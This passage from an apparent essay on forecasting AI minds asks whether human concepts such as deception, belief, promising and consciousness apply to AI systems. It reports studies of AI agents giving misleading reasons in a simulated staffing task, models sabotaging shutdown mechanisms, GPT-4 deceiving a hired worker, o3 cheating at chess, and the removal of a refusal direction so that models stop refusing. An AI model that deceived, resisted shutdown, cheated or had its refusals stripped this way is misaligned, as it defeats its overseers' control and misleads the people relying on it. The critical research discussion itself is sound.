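The word "alien" may even lead people back to imagining human motives. Forget (2026) observes in *Beyond Little Green Men* that people who hear it often picture humanoids with oversized heads and ray guns. Djorgovski traces the alien invasion story to human fears and history, including wars of conquest, colonialism and slavery. An audience that hears "alien species" may therefore think of a humanlike conqueror.

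Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon's warning didn't address what anyone should do. The comparison doesn't either, because a system could represent colours very strangely and be entirely safe, or have a familiar personality and a dangerous goal. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety*, asks the narrower question of how human-like an AI's motivations need to be for safety. Anyone who uses the comparison can make it more precise by naming the feature they expect to be different and the evidence that would show it.

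### Corrections a forecaster can use

The experiments suggest starting from what a system has to do, without naming any animal, person or existing machine. General AI needs ways to use past experience, keep working long enough to finish a task, and get help from others. Human traits meet these requirements, but other arrangements can too:

| Human trait | Requirement | Other ways to meet it |
| --- | --- | --- |
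| Memories of one life | Using past experience | Shared records, or retraining on what many copies did |
| Fear of death | Lasting long enough to finish | Backups, or operators who restart the system |
| Desire for status | Getting others to cooperate | Payment, instructions or agreed protocols |
| Boredom | Not spending too long on one thing | A time limit or a budget |

If the third column lists an easy alternative, the human trait is less likely in a system that learned from little human data. A language model may still show the trait, because the human characters in its training text do.

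Constraints narrow the possibilities further. Djorgovski describes how astronomers can look for advanced civilisations without guessing their motives or radio technology. Any civilisation uses energy and gives off waste heat, so astronomers can search for that heat, though they have to distinguish it from natural sources such as stars hidden in dust.

A similar argument lets us draw a conclusion about an AI spread over data centres on opposite sides of the world without imagining being that AI. If the data centres are 20,000 kilometres apart, a message takes at least 0.1 seconds each way, because light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres per second. A part that produces 1,000 tokens a second will produce 200 before it can receive a reply. The parts must therefore either wait or act for a while without consulting each other, so the system can't be as closely unified as a single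 brain unless it runs slowly.

It also helps to change one feature at a time, because a forecaster who imagines something as different as possible changes everything at once and can't tell which change leads to which consequence. A forecaster could start with a person and add only exact copying. Destroying one copy would then lose only what it had learned since it split from the others, so death would mean something different. The forecaster could then return to the ordinary person and change only the speed, or only the memory. Hanson used this approach at length in his work on emulated brains, keeping the human mind and changing how it runs.

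Changing one feature at a time can miss combinations. If each of ten features can be human or not, there are 10 single changes, 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations in all. Checking the pairs is still manageable, and some matter a great deal, such as copying together with shared memory.

Forecasters working in a group should each list possibilities before seeing anyone else's list. Marsh and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people saw three example creatures, all with four legs, antennae and a tail. Those features then appeared much more often in the creatures they invented, even though they had been told not to copy. Consulting people from different backgrounds may help a little. *Cultural Variations in Evaluation of Creative Work* (Kharkhurin and Yagolkovskiy, 2021) compared drawings by 50 Russian and 50 Emirati students. The Russians departed further from the usual features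 of symmetry, two eyes and four limbs, but only by 0.62 points on a scale from 0 to 6.

Finally, before the system exists, a forecaster should write down which outcomes would be surprising, because a forecast under which nothing would be surprising doesn't predict anything. For a general AI built from a language model, the list might include "it proves new theorems but can't learn a simple card game" or "two copies with the same instructions refuse to cooperate". The forecaster should give each item a probability.

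The forecaster can also use the list to check their own imagination. Suppose it has 20 items, each given a 5% probability, so the forecaster expects one to happen, but four do. If the items are independent, four or more would happen only about 1.6% of the time, so the probabilities were almost certainly too low, and the forecaster should raise them for the next system. The forecaster should also keep a separate count of surprises that nobody listed, because it shows how much probability to leave for possibilities that nobody has imagined.

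## Testing whether a human concept applies to an AI system

Many forecasts about AI use words that people developed to describe one another. A forecast that two copies of an AI system will "refuse to cooperate" might mean only that they will stop exchanging messages, or that each will decide not to help the other. If they have made such a decision, they may stick to it after an engineer repairs the connection between them, and they may hide it. Before giving such an outcome a probability, a forecaster needs to know how much of the human concept applies to the system.

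A test can follow five steps:

1. State what the concept commits us to, beyond the behaviour that prompted someone to use it.
2. List the behaviour it predicts, especially in situations that nobody has tried yet.
3. List rival explanations, starting with those that the system's route makes likely.
4. Look for evidence about mechanism that would favour the concept over its rivals.
5. Decide which of the commitments the evidence supports, and claim only those.

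The first three steps should come before the experiment, because a tester who lists rivals afterwards can easily list only those the results already rule out.

### What "intended to deceive" commits us to

A false statement shows an intention to deceive only if the speaker internally represents the truth and makes the statement because it will mislead someone. If the speaker doesn't represent the truth, the statement is just a mistake. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a UK AI Security Institute critique of research on deceptive AI, argues that a deceiver privately keeps an accurate picture of the facts while giving others a false one. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) similarly separates strategic from reflexive deception based on what the deceiver believes. For example, a moth whose wings look like bark deceives reflexively, because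 it fools birds without having any beliefs about them.

Each commitment predicts behaviour. If a model represents the truth, it should usually answer correctly when nothing is at stake. If it makes false statements to mislead a listener, it should stop when the listener already knows the facts and change its story when the listener becomes suspicious.

*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) describes an experiment that shows how hard these commitments are to check. Four employees of a simulated company each leave a staffing decision to a personal AI agent. Two of them, Alice and Carol, have told colleagues in confidence that they avoid a third, Bob, because of repeated harassment, but either Alice or Carol has to work with him. Their agents can read the private messages. Another agent chairs the discussion and keeps asking for "the actual obstacle". Alice's agent, which nobody has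 told to deceive anyone, can give a false reason, reveal the secret, decline to explain, or give in and let Alice work with Bob.

The main experiment used seven models with downloadable weights and produced 140 agents in Alice's or Carol's position. Of these, 135 tried to keep their employee away from Bob, and 107 of the 135 (79%) gave false or misleading reasons. Some claimed their employee was well suited to the other task, although her messages showed she was better prepared for the one with Bob.

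The statements were misleading, which meets the first commitment. Some evidence also suggests that the agents' aims shaped such statements. In a variant of the experiment, a colleague's meeting request gave Alice's agent a respectable excuse for missing a meeting with Bob. In a control where Alice didn't want to avoid Bob, agents treated the request as optional and didn't cite it as an obstacle. So an agent that does cite it is probably doing so because Alice wants to avoid Bob.

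It is less clear whether the agents represented the truth. In their written reasoning, they often acknowledged evidence against their own claims and still concluded that the claims weren't false. Taraz and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, the term psychologists use when people reason towards the conclusion they want. We would hesitate to call a person who did this a liar. For this reason, Taraz and colleagues leave intention out of their definition and say that an agent attempts to deceive another if it systematically tries to make the other believe something false.

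### Explanations that don't need an intention

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that research on human-like misbehaviour in AI often claims more than its evidence supports. They point out that the same outward behaviour can come from a real internal goal or from something simpler. For a language model, at least four rivals to an intention are worth listing:

- **A mistake.** Pretraining rewards plausible text whether or not it is true. A mistake should also appear when nobody benefits from it.
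- **An ambiguous instruction.** Post-training rewards models for following instructions, and instructions can conflict. The behaviour should mostly vanish when someone states plainly which instruction comes first.
- **Role-play.** Pretraining text includes countless stories about schemers. The behaviour should become rarer when researchers keep the conflict but remove the dramatic setting.
- **A habit shaped by reward.** Training that rewards finished tasks can strengthen whatever finishes them. The false statements should follow the chance to finish the task, whatever the listener believes.

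Gupta and colleagues describe a study in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even when instructed to allow shutdown, which looks like self-preservation. A later investigation found that much of the behaviour came from ambiguous instructions and incentives to complete the task. Summerfield and colleagues suggest checking such results with a harmless story. If a model wavers between two desserts when given contradictory instructions about which to recommend, its wavering between a task and a shutdown command may also be only a response to contradictory instructions.

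Role-play doesn't rule out an intention to deceive. If the assistant is itself a character, as the persona selection model holds, a character can have that intention. The question is then whether the same character appears outside the scenario.

One experiment seldom rules out every competing explanation. Suppose a model has made a false statement, and a mistake is already unlikely because the model answers correctly elsewhere. A forecaster gives the remaining explanations equal probability and runs two tests. In the first, researchers tell the model plainly that honesty takes priority over everything else, and the false statements continue. In the second, the listener already knows the truth, and the false statements stop. The percentages below are illustrative.

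| Explanation | Before | Chance of the first result | After one test | Chance of the second result | After both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguous instruction | 25% | 10% | 6% | 30% | 3% |
| Role-play | 25% | 50% | 29% | 40% | 22% |
| Reward habit | 25% | 50% | 29% | 30% | 16% |
| Intention to deceive | 25% | 60% | 35% | 90% | 59% |

The first test nearly rules out an ambiguous instruction as the explanation, but it makes all the other explanations more likely, including role-play and habit. The second test gives stronger evidence of intention because it checks for something that only intention strongly predicts. Repeating the first test a hundred times would make its result more certain but would do little more to distinguish intention from role-play.

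Ambiguous instructions remain a serious alternative explanation for the results of the staffing experiment. The agents were told to serve their employee and keep her secrets, while the chair demanded a reason. With no confidentiality instruction, 71% of agents disclosed the wish to avoid Bob, compared with 29% under the standard instruction and 1% under a strong one. A useful next test would be to order the agents directly to be honest even if it means failing the task.

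Sometimes even the rate of the behaviour is uncertain. Gupta and colleagues had several AI judges re-score the same answers from models with emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow narrow training. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on how borderline scores were treated. They also fine-tuned a small model on unpopular but harmless tastes, and 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. A 6% rate after training on sinister content therefore can't be attributed to that content without a harmless comparison. In another audit, they found that 27 of the 150 scenarios in a deception benchmark had at least one version that left out the facts the model was supposed to be hiding.

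### Evidence from inside the system

Researchers can look for an intention by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity. From examples of honest and deceptive answers, the probe learns which patterns of activity distinguish them. It might detect lies that aren't apparent from the answers alone, but it might also detect something that merely accompanies lies in its training examples.

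Gupta and colleagues tested two existing deception probes for Llama 3.3 70B on answers that contained falsehoods but deceived nobody. In one test, the model played an actor who had to recite the line "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week." In others, it answered sarcastically or played a game called Wrong Answers Only. Both probes flagged between 87% and 100% of these answers as deceptive. They flagged fewer than 36% when the model translated or paraphrased someone else's lie. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant with mistaken beliefs, one probe flagged 96% of its answers and the other flagged 4%.

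Suppose a probe flags 95% of real lies and 90% of rehearsed lines, and an answer is equally likely to be either. A flag raises the probability of a lie from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or 51%. The probe could still be useful where nobody is acting or joking, so these results limit the settings in which a probe is informative. They also cover only two probes and one model.

A model's explanation of why it did something may not describe what happened inside it. One demonstration comes from two papers Anthropic published in 2025 on tracing the steps between a model's input and output. In one task, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59. The researchers broke the model's internal activity into features and traced which ones drove the answer. To find out what each feature did, they recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

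The model computed the answer along two paths at once. One path combined something near 36 with something near 60 to get a sum near 92. In the other path, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together gave the right answer.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the trace showed the same two paths as before. According to the researchers, the model learned to do sums and to describe them in separate ways. Training adjusted its weights until the sums came out right, whereas its descriptions imitate the explanations that people write.

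They also tested whether the last-digit feature causes the model's answers. The feature is active in some texts that contain no explicit sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. To predict the year, the model in effect adds 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, and gets 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 plus 9 with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the feature produced the specific error that the explanation predicts.

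The experiment covers simple tasks in one older model, and its technique reveals only part of what happens inside the model. But it shows that a fluent account of a method can be false without being a lie. The model's description was untrue, which meets the first commitment of deception, but nothing suggests that the model had an accurate account of its method to report. People can't fully report how their own brains work either.

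A model's account of its motives may have the same weakness, so a written thought such as "I should hide this" is evidence of a motive, but not proof. Summerfield and colleagues cite work in which researchers gave models a hint about the right answer. The hint often changed the models' answers, but the models mentioned it in their written reasoning in only 20–30% of cases.

### Deciding what the evidence supports

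Gupta and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence by the claims each can support. *Behavioural* evidence shows how often a model does something in a particular setting. *Functional* evidence shows that the behaviour reliably has some effect, such as leaving people with false beliefs, across reasonable changes of wording and situation. *Causal-mechanistic* evidence shows why the behaviour happens. Researchers get it by changing a suspected cause and ruling out alternatives, and Gupta and colleagues require it for claims about intent.

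One study they cite shows that this standard can be met. Researchers found a direction in the internal activity of several models that seemed to control whether the models refused harmful requests. When they removed it, the models stopped refusing, but their performance on general tests stayed about the same. For a comparable result on deception, researchers would need to find an internal representation of "this will mislead the listener" and show that removing it stopped false statements meant to mislead but not jokes, fiction or honest mistakes.

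By this standard, the staffing experiment gives strong behavioural evidence that the agents offered misleading reasons, and some evidence that their aims influenced those reasons. It gives little functional evidence about people, because the listeners were other AI agents. The experiment supports saying that the agents misled others in pursuit of a goal, but not yet that they lied, because it doesn't establish that they knew their statements were false.

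Waiting for evidence about mechanism could be dangerous when the possible harm is large, and Gupta and colleagues accept that companies have used calls for more evidence to delay rules on tobacco and fossil fuels. They argue that behavioural evidence can already justify monitoring, follow-up research and incident reporting. This seems right, since someone deciding whether to let an agent negotiate contracts should worry about a 79% rate of misleading reasons whatever its cause. The cause matters more for predicting what the agent will do elsewhere. If a confused instruction is to blame, rewriting it should help, but an agent with a hidden goal may find another way to pursue it.

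### The signing apes

Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI "scheming", the covert, strategic pursuit of goals that people don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. By 1978 many researchers thought conversation with apes was close.

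The psychologist Herb Terrace had hoped that chimpanzees could learn language. He recorded his own chimpanzee, Nim, interacting with its trainers, and his statistical analysis showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs, which repeated "give", "orange", "me", "eat" and "you" with no grammar. A simpler explanation was that Nim had learned to keep signing until food or tickles arrived. Terrace's work led to a collapse in funding for ape language research.

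The rivals that Terrace identified resemble those on a language model's list. Nim's cues from trainers correspond to prompts that suggest the bad behaviour, and his signing for treats corresponds to a habit shaped by reward. Summerfield and colleagues find similar problems in studies of AI:

- In a widely repeated story, OpenAI's GPT-4 told a hired worker that it was blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. A researcher had suggested the hiring site and operated it on the model's behalf.
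- Researchers who studied whether models deliberately underperform on tests told the models to give wrong answers, so the result may show only that models follow instructions.
- In a study of cheating at chess, the model o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which is good evidence of cheating. But the study's definition also counted unexpected moves, which could simply be bad ones.

They also object to describing models as "willing" or "pretending". A model can take on many roles, so they compare it to an actor playing a gangster, whose performance is little evidence of what the actor wants or will do offstage.

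One researcher who had worked on several of the criticised studies agreed that measuring how often a model misbehaves needs proper controls. But a single failure can refute the claim that a model always follows its rules, so looking for one is a legitimate reason to run a study. The researcher strongly defended mental vocabulary because it suits the characters that a model plays, and users nearly always meet the default assistant character. Another defender added that any definition of strategic deception has to mention what the deceiver believes, so studying it requires attributing beliefs.

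The actor comparison seems to favour the defenders on this point. An actor plays a role only during the play, but the system plays the assistant whenever people use it, so the assistant's character is a good guide to most of what users will see. Summerfield and colleagues are still right that the scenario matters, because a character that blackmails someone in a story designed to leave no other option may never do so in an office. The staffing experiment avoids several of the older studies' faults, because it counts every agent, gives no instruction to deceive and includes controls. But it removes easy alternatives, such as handing the decision to someone else, so its 79% rate isn't an estimate for ordinary work.

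### Belief and desire when the mechanism is unknown

The defenders assume that a model, or a character it plays, can have beliefs. Whether it can depends partly on what a belief is, which philosophers disagree about. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) applies the main accounts of belief to language agents, which combine a language model with files that record the agent's observations, plans and goals. The accounts differ in how much a tester must know about how the system works inside.

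| Account | What it takes to believe something | What a tester needs to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dispositionalism | A tendency to act as if it were true, given one's desires | Behaviour in many situations |
| Interpretationism | Behaviour that makes best sense if one has the belief | Behaviour, and whether simpler descriptions explain it as well |
| Commonsense functionalism | A state that plays the everyday role of a belief | That some state plays the role, but not how it works in detail |
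| Representationalism | An internal item with the right meaning and the right effects | Which internal items exist and what they cause |
| Psychofunctionalism | A state with the role that the science of human cognition gives to beliefs | How closely the internal organisation matches ours |

The main example is a group of agents in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent's description gave it the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked which activities they would like, and used the replies in its plans. On a dispositional account, it wanted to hold a party because it tended to act in ways that would bring one about. An interpretationist would add that only this goal connects its many conversations.

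Commonsense functionalism gives the same answer, because the agent's designers built its records of goals and observations to work the way we ordinarily think desires and beliefs work. Representationalism requires more, but this agent's interior is easy to inspect because it stores sentences in English, and those sentences affect what it does. Inspection would be harder for a system whose beliefs were spread across billions of weights. A representationalist should still check that the stored sentences drive the agent's behaviour, because written reasoning often leaves out a hint that influenced the answer.

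Under psychofunctionalism, the agent may not have beliefs or desires, because its internal organisation is so different from a human's. If a belief must have the links to memory, attention and emotion that psychologists find in people, a text file that a language model consults probably doesn't qualify. The standard objection is that this is chauvinistic, since it could also rule out beliefs in intelligent aliens who built cities and signed treaties. A defender can reply that the aliens would have something like beliefs, and that psychologists should study it under another name.

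Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers in the dispositional sense, because it gives correct sums across many problems. But it doesn't add the way its own explanation describes, and it would fail a test that required the human procedure. The dispositional sense is enough for a forecaster who only wants to know whether its sums will be right, but someone predicting which sums it will get wrong needs to know about the two paths it uses to compute them.

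The behavioural accounts don't attribute beliefs to everything that responds to its surroundings, such as a thermostat. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that talk of beliefs is justified only when it explains a system better than treating it as a physical object or a designed device. He calls predicting a system by attributing beliefs to it the *intentional stance*. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such descriptions can be useful without being evidence that a system has intentionality, meaning states that are really about things. Interpretationists would disagree, because they deny that such descriptions can be useful without being true.

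These accounts also face a more practical problem. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that a change of context easily alters what a language model seems to believe, and that models often treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If a model treats a chemical as safe in one conversation and deadly in another, it may be playing two characters, or it may have no belief about the chemical at all. The dispositional test therefore needs to cover many contexts, and a claim about belief should specify the range of contexts it applies to.

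### Aliens, mimics and consciousness

Some accounts of belief also require conscious experience. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends one in which a being with the right behaviour but no experiences would be only a borderline believer. Behavioural tests seem weakest for conscious experience, because a system could apparently act as if it felt something without feeling anything. Since no theory of consciousness is generally accepted, Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) propose provisional default attitudes in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*.

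Their first argument concerns aliens. They call an entity *behaviourally sophisticated* if it is capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation, and they assume that such entities have evolved, or will evolve, at least a thousand times in the observable universe. If humans were the only conscious ones, we would be inexplicably lucky, as if the Earth lay at the exact centre of the universe. The argument applies the principle of mediocrity to consciousness as a default that evidence can override.

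This shows only that consciousness isn't extremely rare among such beings. To justify presuming that any given sophisticated species is conscious, Schwitzgebel and Pober add a principle of simplicity. If some sophisticated aliens lacked consciousness, they should also differ from the conscious ones in some other striking way. An inability to learn flexibly, for example, might be grounds for doubt. Without such grounds, we should treat sophisticated aliens as conscious.

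An obvious objection is that any unusual human trait could be used this way, even having ten fingers, though it is no surprise that few boulders have them. Schwitzgebel and Pober answer that the trait must be special, as a royal flush is special in poker and an arbitrary hand is not, even though each exact hand is equally rare. They add that the comparison group can't be one we already know differs from us.

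The observation selection effect raises a harder problem, as it did for Narrow and Wide. If only conscious beings count as observers, humanity isn't a random draw from sophisticated species, so our being conscious doesn't show that most of the others are too. Schwitzgebel and Pober suggest defining observers by their behaviour, which would let us treat humanity as a random draw. That works only if we could have been one of the unconscious species, and anyone who thinks such a species has no point of view will reject it. The appeal to simplicity doesn't depend on the draw, so it is probably the stronger part of the argument.

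Their second argument explains why a chatbot that behaves like a person doesn't get the same default. In *mimicry*, one thing has a feature because it resembles a feature of something else, which an audience reads as a sign of some further fact. For example, a gopher snake shaking its tail in dry brush sounds like a rattlesnake. The rattlesnake's sound indicates venom, but the gopher snake makes its sound because of how predators react to the resemblance. Similarly, when a person says "hello", it usually indicates an intention to greet, but a toy says it because its makers expected children to hear it that way.

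Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that language models are mimics in this sense. Pretraining reinforces whatever matches human text, so a model's output depends on that text, and a change in the world affects it only by changing the text. When a model writes that it is delighted to help, the best explanation is that people write such things. The words are therefore weak evidence of delight, although the same words from an alien with no connection to us would be good evidence of something.

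The mimicry argument doesn't show that language models lack consciousness, because a mimic can have the feature it seems to have. Sometimes the easiest way to imitate something is to acquire it. An animal that had to behave for years as if it had a long-term memory would do best to have one. The same could be true of some features a language model imitates, if its audience is demanding enough. But the argument shifts the burden of proof to whoever says the system is conscious, and Schwitzgebel and Pober doubt that any current argument would persuade most experts.

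They also concede that post-training weakens the argument, because developers can reward a model for being correct or for reaching a goal. The argument would no longer apply if developers trained models mainly on their success in the world. It already applies less to some abilities. When a model produces a proof that a computer can check, resemblance to human proofs doesn't explain why the proof is correct, so mimicry gives no reason to doubt that the model can do mathematics. A model's remarks about its feelings can't be checked this way, so the argument still applies to them in full.

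Schwitzgebel and Pober reject the principle that we should apply the same tests to aliens and robots, because a system's history affects what its behaviour is evidence of. They accept that if the two were alike in everything that matters for consciousness, both or neither would have it. For the same reason, they say we can't infer that a model knows the capital of California from its answering "Sacramento". A dispositionalist would say that if the model answers and acts correctly in enough situations, it does know the capital, because there is nothing more to knowing it.

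### Whether consciousness needs our biology

Mimicry aside, an AI system might lack consciousness because of what it is made of. Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, argue that consciousness can occur in substantially different materials, or *substrates*. Their argument has three premises:

1. The universe contains at least a thousand behaviourally sophisticated species, counting past and future ones.
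2. These species have substantially different substrates.
3. Some of the species with different substrates are conscious.

The first premise requires only one technological civilisation per billion galaxies, which is modest by the standards of astrobiology. In one survey, the median estimate was more than one per galaxy at some point in the galaxy's lifetime. But if intelligence is as hard to evolve as in Shulman and Bostrom's Hard Intelligence scenario, we are almost certainly the only example in the observable universe.

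Chemistry supports the second premise. Life on Earth builds its proteins from 20 amino acids, but about 10^54 other sets are possible using the same elements, and researchers have found thousands that appear to work as well by some measures. Life in clouds of sulfuric acid might use silicon alongside carbon, though molecules with a silicon backbone are almost certainly unsuitable for life. The third premise follows from the Copernican argument. If at least 20% of a thousand species are conscious, it would be odd if all 200 or more happened to share our chemistry.

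In the usual argument for the same conclusion, surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with silicon chips that do exactly the same job. The person would behave the same throughout and report no change, so the chips must support consciousness. Critics such as Rosa Cao, Ned Block and Peter Godfrey-Smith reply that no chip could do exactly the same job. Neurons respond to blood flow, to gases that pass through cell membranes, and to slow changes inside the cell, so only another neuron could match one precisely. Pober and Schwitzgebel accept this criticism. It suggests that human-like consciousness may need something very like a human brain, but doesn't show that every kind of consciousness does.

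The argument covers differences between living things, so even if it succeeds, it doesn't show that computer chips can support consciousness. Pober and Schwitzgebel disagree about what to conclude. Pober thinks we should assume that a material can't support consciousness until we have a reason to think it can, and that the argument provides no such reason for current chips. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we accept materials other than our own, excluding chips needs a justification, provided that they can support sophisticated enough behaviour. In Nautilus' *Aliens Probably Have Consciousness*, he says that he aims to shift the burden of proof, and that both of them are somewhat sceptical that future AI could be conscious, Pober more so.

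This disagreement has little practical effect for today's language models, because Schwitzgebel accepts their mimicry of humans as a reason not to presume they are conscious. It would matter for a general AI that learned mainly by acting in the world, with little human text. Such a system might plan, communicate and cooperate as well as any alien without copying us. Schwitzgebel's position would then favour treating it as conscious unless someone found a reason not to, while Pober's would still require evidence that chips can support consciousness at all.

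## Choosing between keeping, narrowing and replacing a concept

Testing a concept on an AI system shows which of the concept's implications hold, but a forecaster still has to choose a word for what the system does. Suppose an AI agent "promises" to send a report by Friday. When a person promises something, we expect them to remember it, try to do it, feel bound by it and accept blame if they fail. If the agent writes the task in a file and usually carries it out, it meets only the first two expectations. The forecaster could keep the word "promise", because remembering and trying are enough for planning the week. They could narrow it to mean that the agent records a commitment and acts on it as long as the file survives. Or they could replace it with a new word and learn what that word implies by watching the agent.

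### Keeping the familiar word

Keeping a familiar word lets people reuse the predictions that come with it. Marks and colleagues, for example, recommend treating an AI assistant as a human-like character. Someone who does this and learns that an assistant flatters its users can guess that it will also play down bad news, and then check whether it does.

Familiar concepts can also fit a system that never learned from people. AlphaZero, for example, contains human chess concepts. According to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), nothing in its training rewarded human-like play, so the concepts probably reflect the game itself, which is the same for every player. The example gives weaker support for keeping words such as "loyalty", because their meaning depends on how people live together.

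But a familiar word also brings implications that nobody has checked. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) gives the example of a "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI found in 2017, a single unit whose activity matched fairly well whether a sentence was positive or negative. Researchers who call it "sentiment" will tend to assume that the unit also matches human judgments in cases they haven't tried.

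### Narrowing a concept to the part that applies

Shanahan's *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* warns against giving words such as "consciousness" radically new uses. People learned to use these words among others who have bodies and share a world, and a chatbot has no body in that sense. But people in every culture have talked about ghosts, angels and gods, so speaking of a mind without a body may not be a radically new use. The paper asks what consciousness and selfhood could be in a chatbot, and which of our usual assumptions we would have to give up.

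Shanahan's treatment of time shows how this works. A language model produces one token at a time, and its operator could pause the computation between two tokens for a second or a year without changing the output. Nobody can pause a brain like this, because it has to keep up with events around it. Shanahan argues that if we are willing to speak of the model's experience at all, nothing in its structure stops that experience from including the recent past and the near future. The model takes the conversation so far into account whenever it produces a token, and its task is to predict what comes next. The possibility of pausing it therefore doesn't imply that any experience it had would be what the psychologist William James called a "glow-worm spark", which lights up only the present moment.

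One part of the ordinary idea of living in the present might apply to a chatbot, while another part, keeping pace with the world, does not. Shanahan thinks such descriptions can at best "ring true", as a good metaphor does, and that trying to describe a chatbot this way stretches the language of consciousness to breaking point.

Shanahan also thinks that narrowing a concept sometimes leaves nothing of it. He concludes that the concept of consciousness can't apply to the completely inscrutable entity he imagines. Someone persuaded by Nagel's essay on bats would object that the entity might have experiences our concepts can't describe. Shanahan thinks this objection comes from a mistaken picture of experience as something hidden inside.

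A forecaster can use the narrowed description without settling this dispute, because predictions follow from it. If an operator halts a chatbot for a week in the middle of a sentence, the chatbot should finish the sentence as if nothing had happened. It should show impatience only if something in its input reveals the delay. Shanahan limits his discussion to systems like the chatbots of early 2024, without tools or memory between conversations. An agent that controls a robot must keep pace with the world, so a forecaster would have to decide again which parts of the concept apply to it.

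### Teaching a model a new word

Hewitt and colleagues think that people and machines divide up the world differently, and that using old words for new things hides this. They recommend *neologisms*, new words for machine concepts that people need to learn or for human concepts that machines need to learn. A useful new word would be neither too detailed nor too broad. A list of every weight in a network is too detailed to help anyone understand it, while "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material" is too broad to predict much.

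They accept that a long enough description in ordinary words might express any concept, but argue that long descriptions are clumsy and hard to combine, whereas a short word such as "house" can form part of "houseboat" and "courthouse". On that view, replacing a concept is largely a matter of convenience, at least for concepts people can describe.

Another objection is that larger models will come to share our concepts anyway. One reply is that superhuman systems will probably widen the gap between their concepts and ours, since they will do things we don't know how to do. Evidence on how networks represent the world gives this reply some support, because different networks represent broad categories similarly but agree much less on finer ones.

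Their method for teaching a model a word depends on how a language model reads. It first turns every token into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and does all its further calculations on those lists. The method has three steps:

1. Add a new word to the model's vocabulary, with an embedding copied from an existing word.
2. Put the word into ordinary requests, and pair each request with a response that fits the intended meaning and one that doesn't.
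3. Adjust the new embedding, and nothing else, until the model favours the fitting responses.

In symbols, training looks for the embedding E that makes the average loss as small as possible:

min over E of the average of L(request, fitting response, unfitting response)

The rest of the model stays frozen, so it behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

In the length experiment, researchers gave a small Google model, Gemma 2B, a new word to use in place of "ensure" in requests such as "Ensure that the response is between 600-1000 words". They trained it on 700 instructions. With "ensure", the model never met the length limits in the test instructions. When asked for a tiramisu recipe of 600 to 1,000 words, for example, it fell 344 words short. With the new word, many more responses met the limits.

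In the diversity experiment, researchers trained a new word to mean "give a response unlike the previous ones", then had the model repeatedly guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would find the number within ten guesses 69% of the time, since 1 − (8/9)^10 = 0.69. Without the new word, the model nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20% chance of finding the number even after 100 guesses. Adding the word made its guesses much more varied and greatly increased its chance of success.

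Length and variety are human concepts, however, and "longer" and "more varied" already name them. These experiments show that a new word can give people better control over a model, but not that the model has concepts we lack. A third experiment started from the model's own judgments. The model rated its answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained a word for what it rated highly. Answers requested as "extremely" good in this sense had an average rating of 3.8, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good ones. The model often gave refusals its lowest ratings, and when asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good, it refused to provide one. This is a discovery about the model, but it is easy to describe in English.

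### When ordinary words are enough

In a follow-up study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested how well ordinary English can replace the new words. They taught the larger Gemma-3-4B seven words for simple features, such as flattery, wrong answers, very short answers and overuse of "like". They then asked the model what each word meant, had another model condense its replies into a description, and used the description in place of the word. They measured how much of the gap between the model's normal answers and the training examples the word and the description each closed.

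| What the request contained | Average share of the gap closed |
| --- | --- |
| The new word | 92% |
| A description in plain English | 83% |
| The best single synonym the model offered | 39% |

The description did nearly as well as the new word on average, though it closed only 32% of the gap for overuse of "like". But the researchers had produced the training examples by giving another model English instructions, so we would expect English to be able to express these concepts. A harder test used answers to which Gemini, a stronger model, would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. Everyday English has no word for this quality. The new word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% for five examples in the request. The experiment didn't compare the word with an English description.

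The study also found that a familiar word can mean something unexpected to a model. The model gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that it had learned from single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", its replies shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Replies from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also became shorter, with the median falling from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of both projects, says that nobody yet knows when a model can explain what it has learned in this way.

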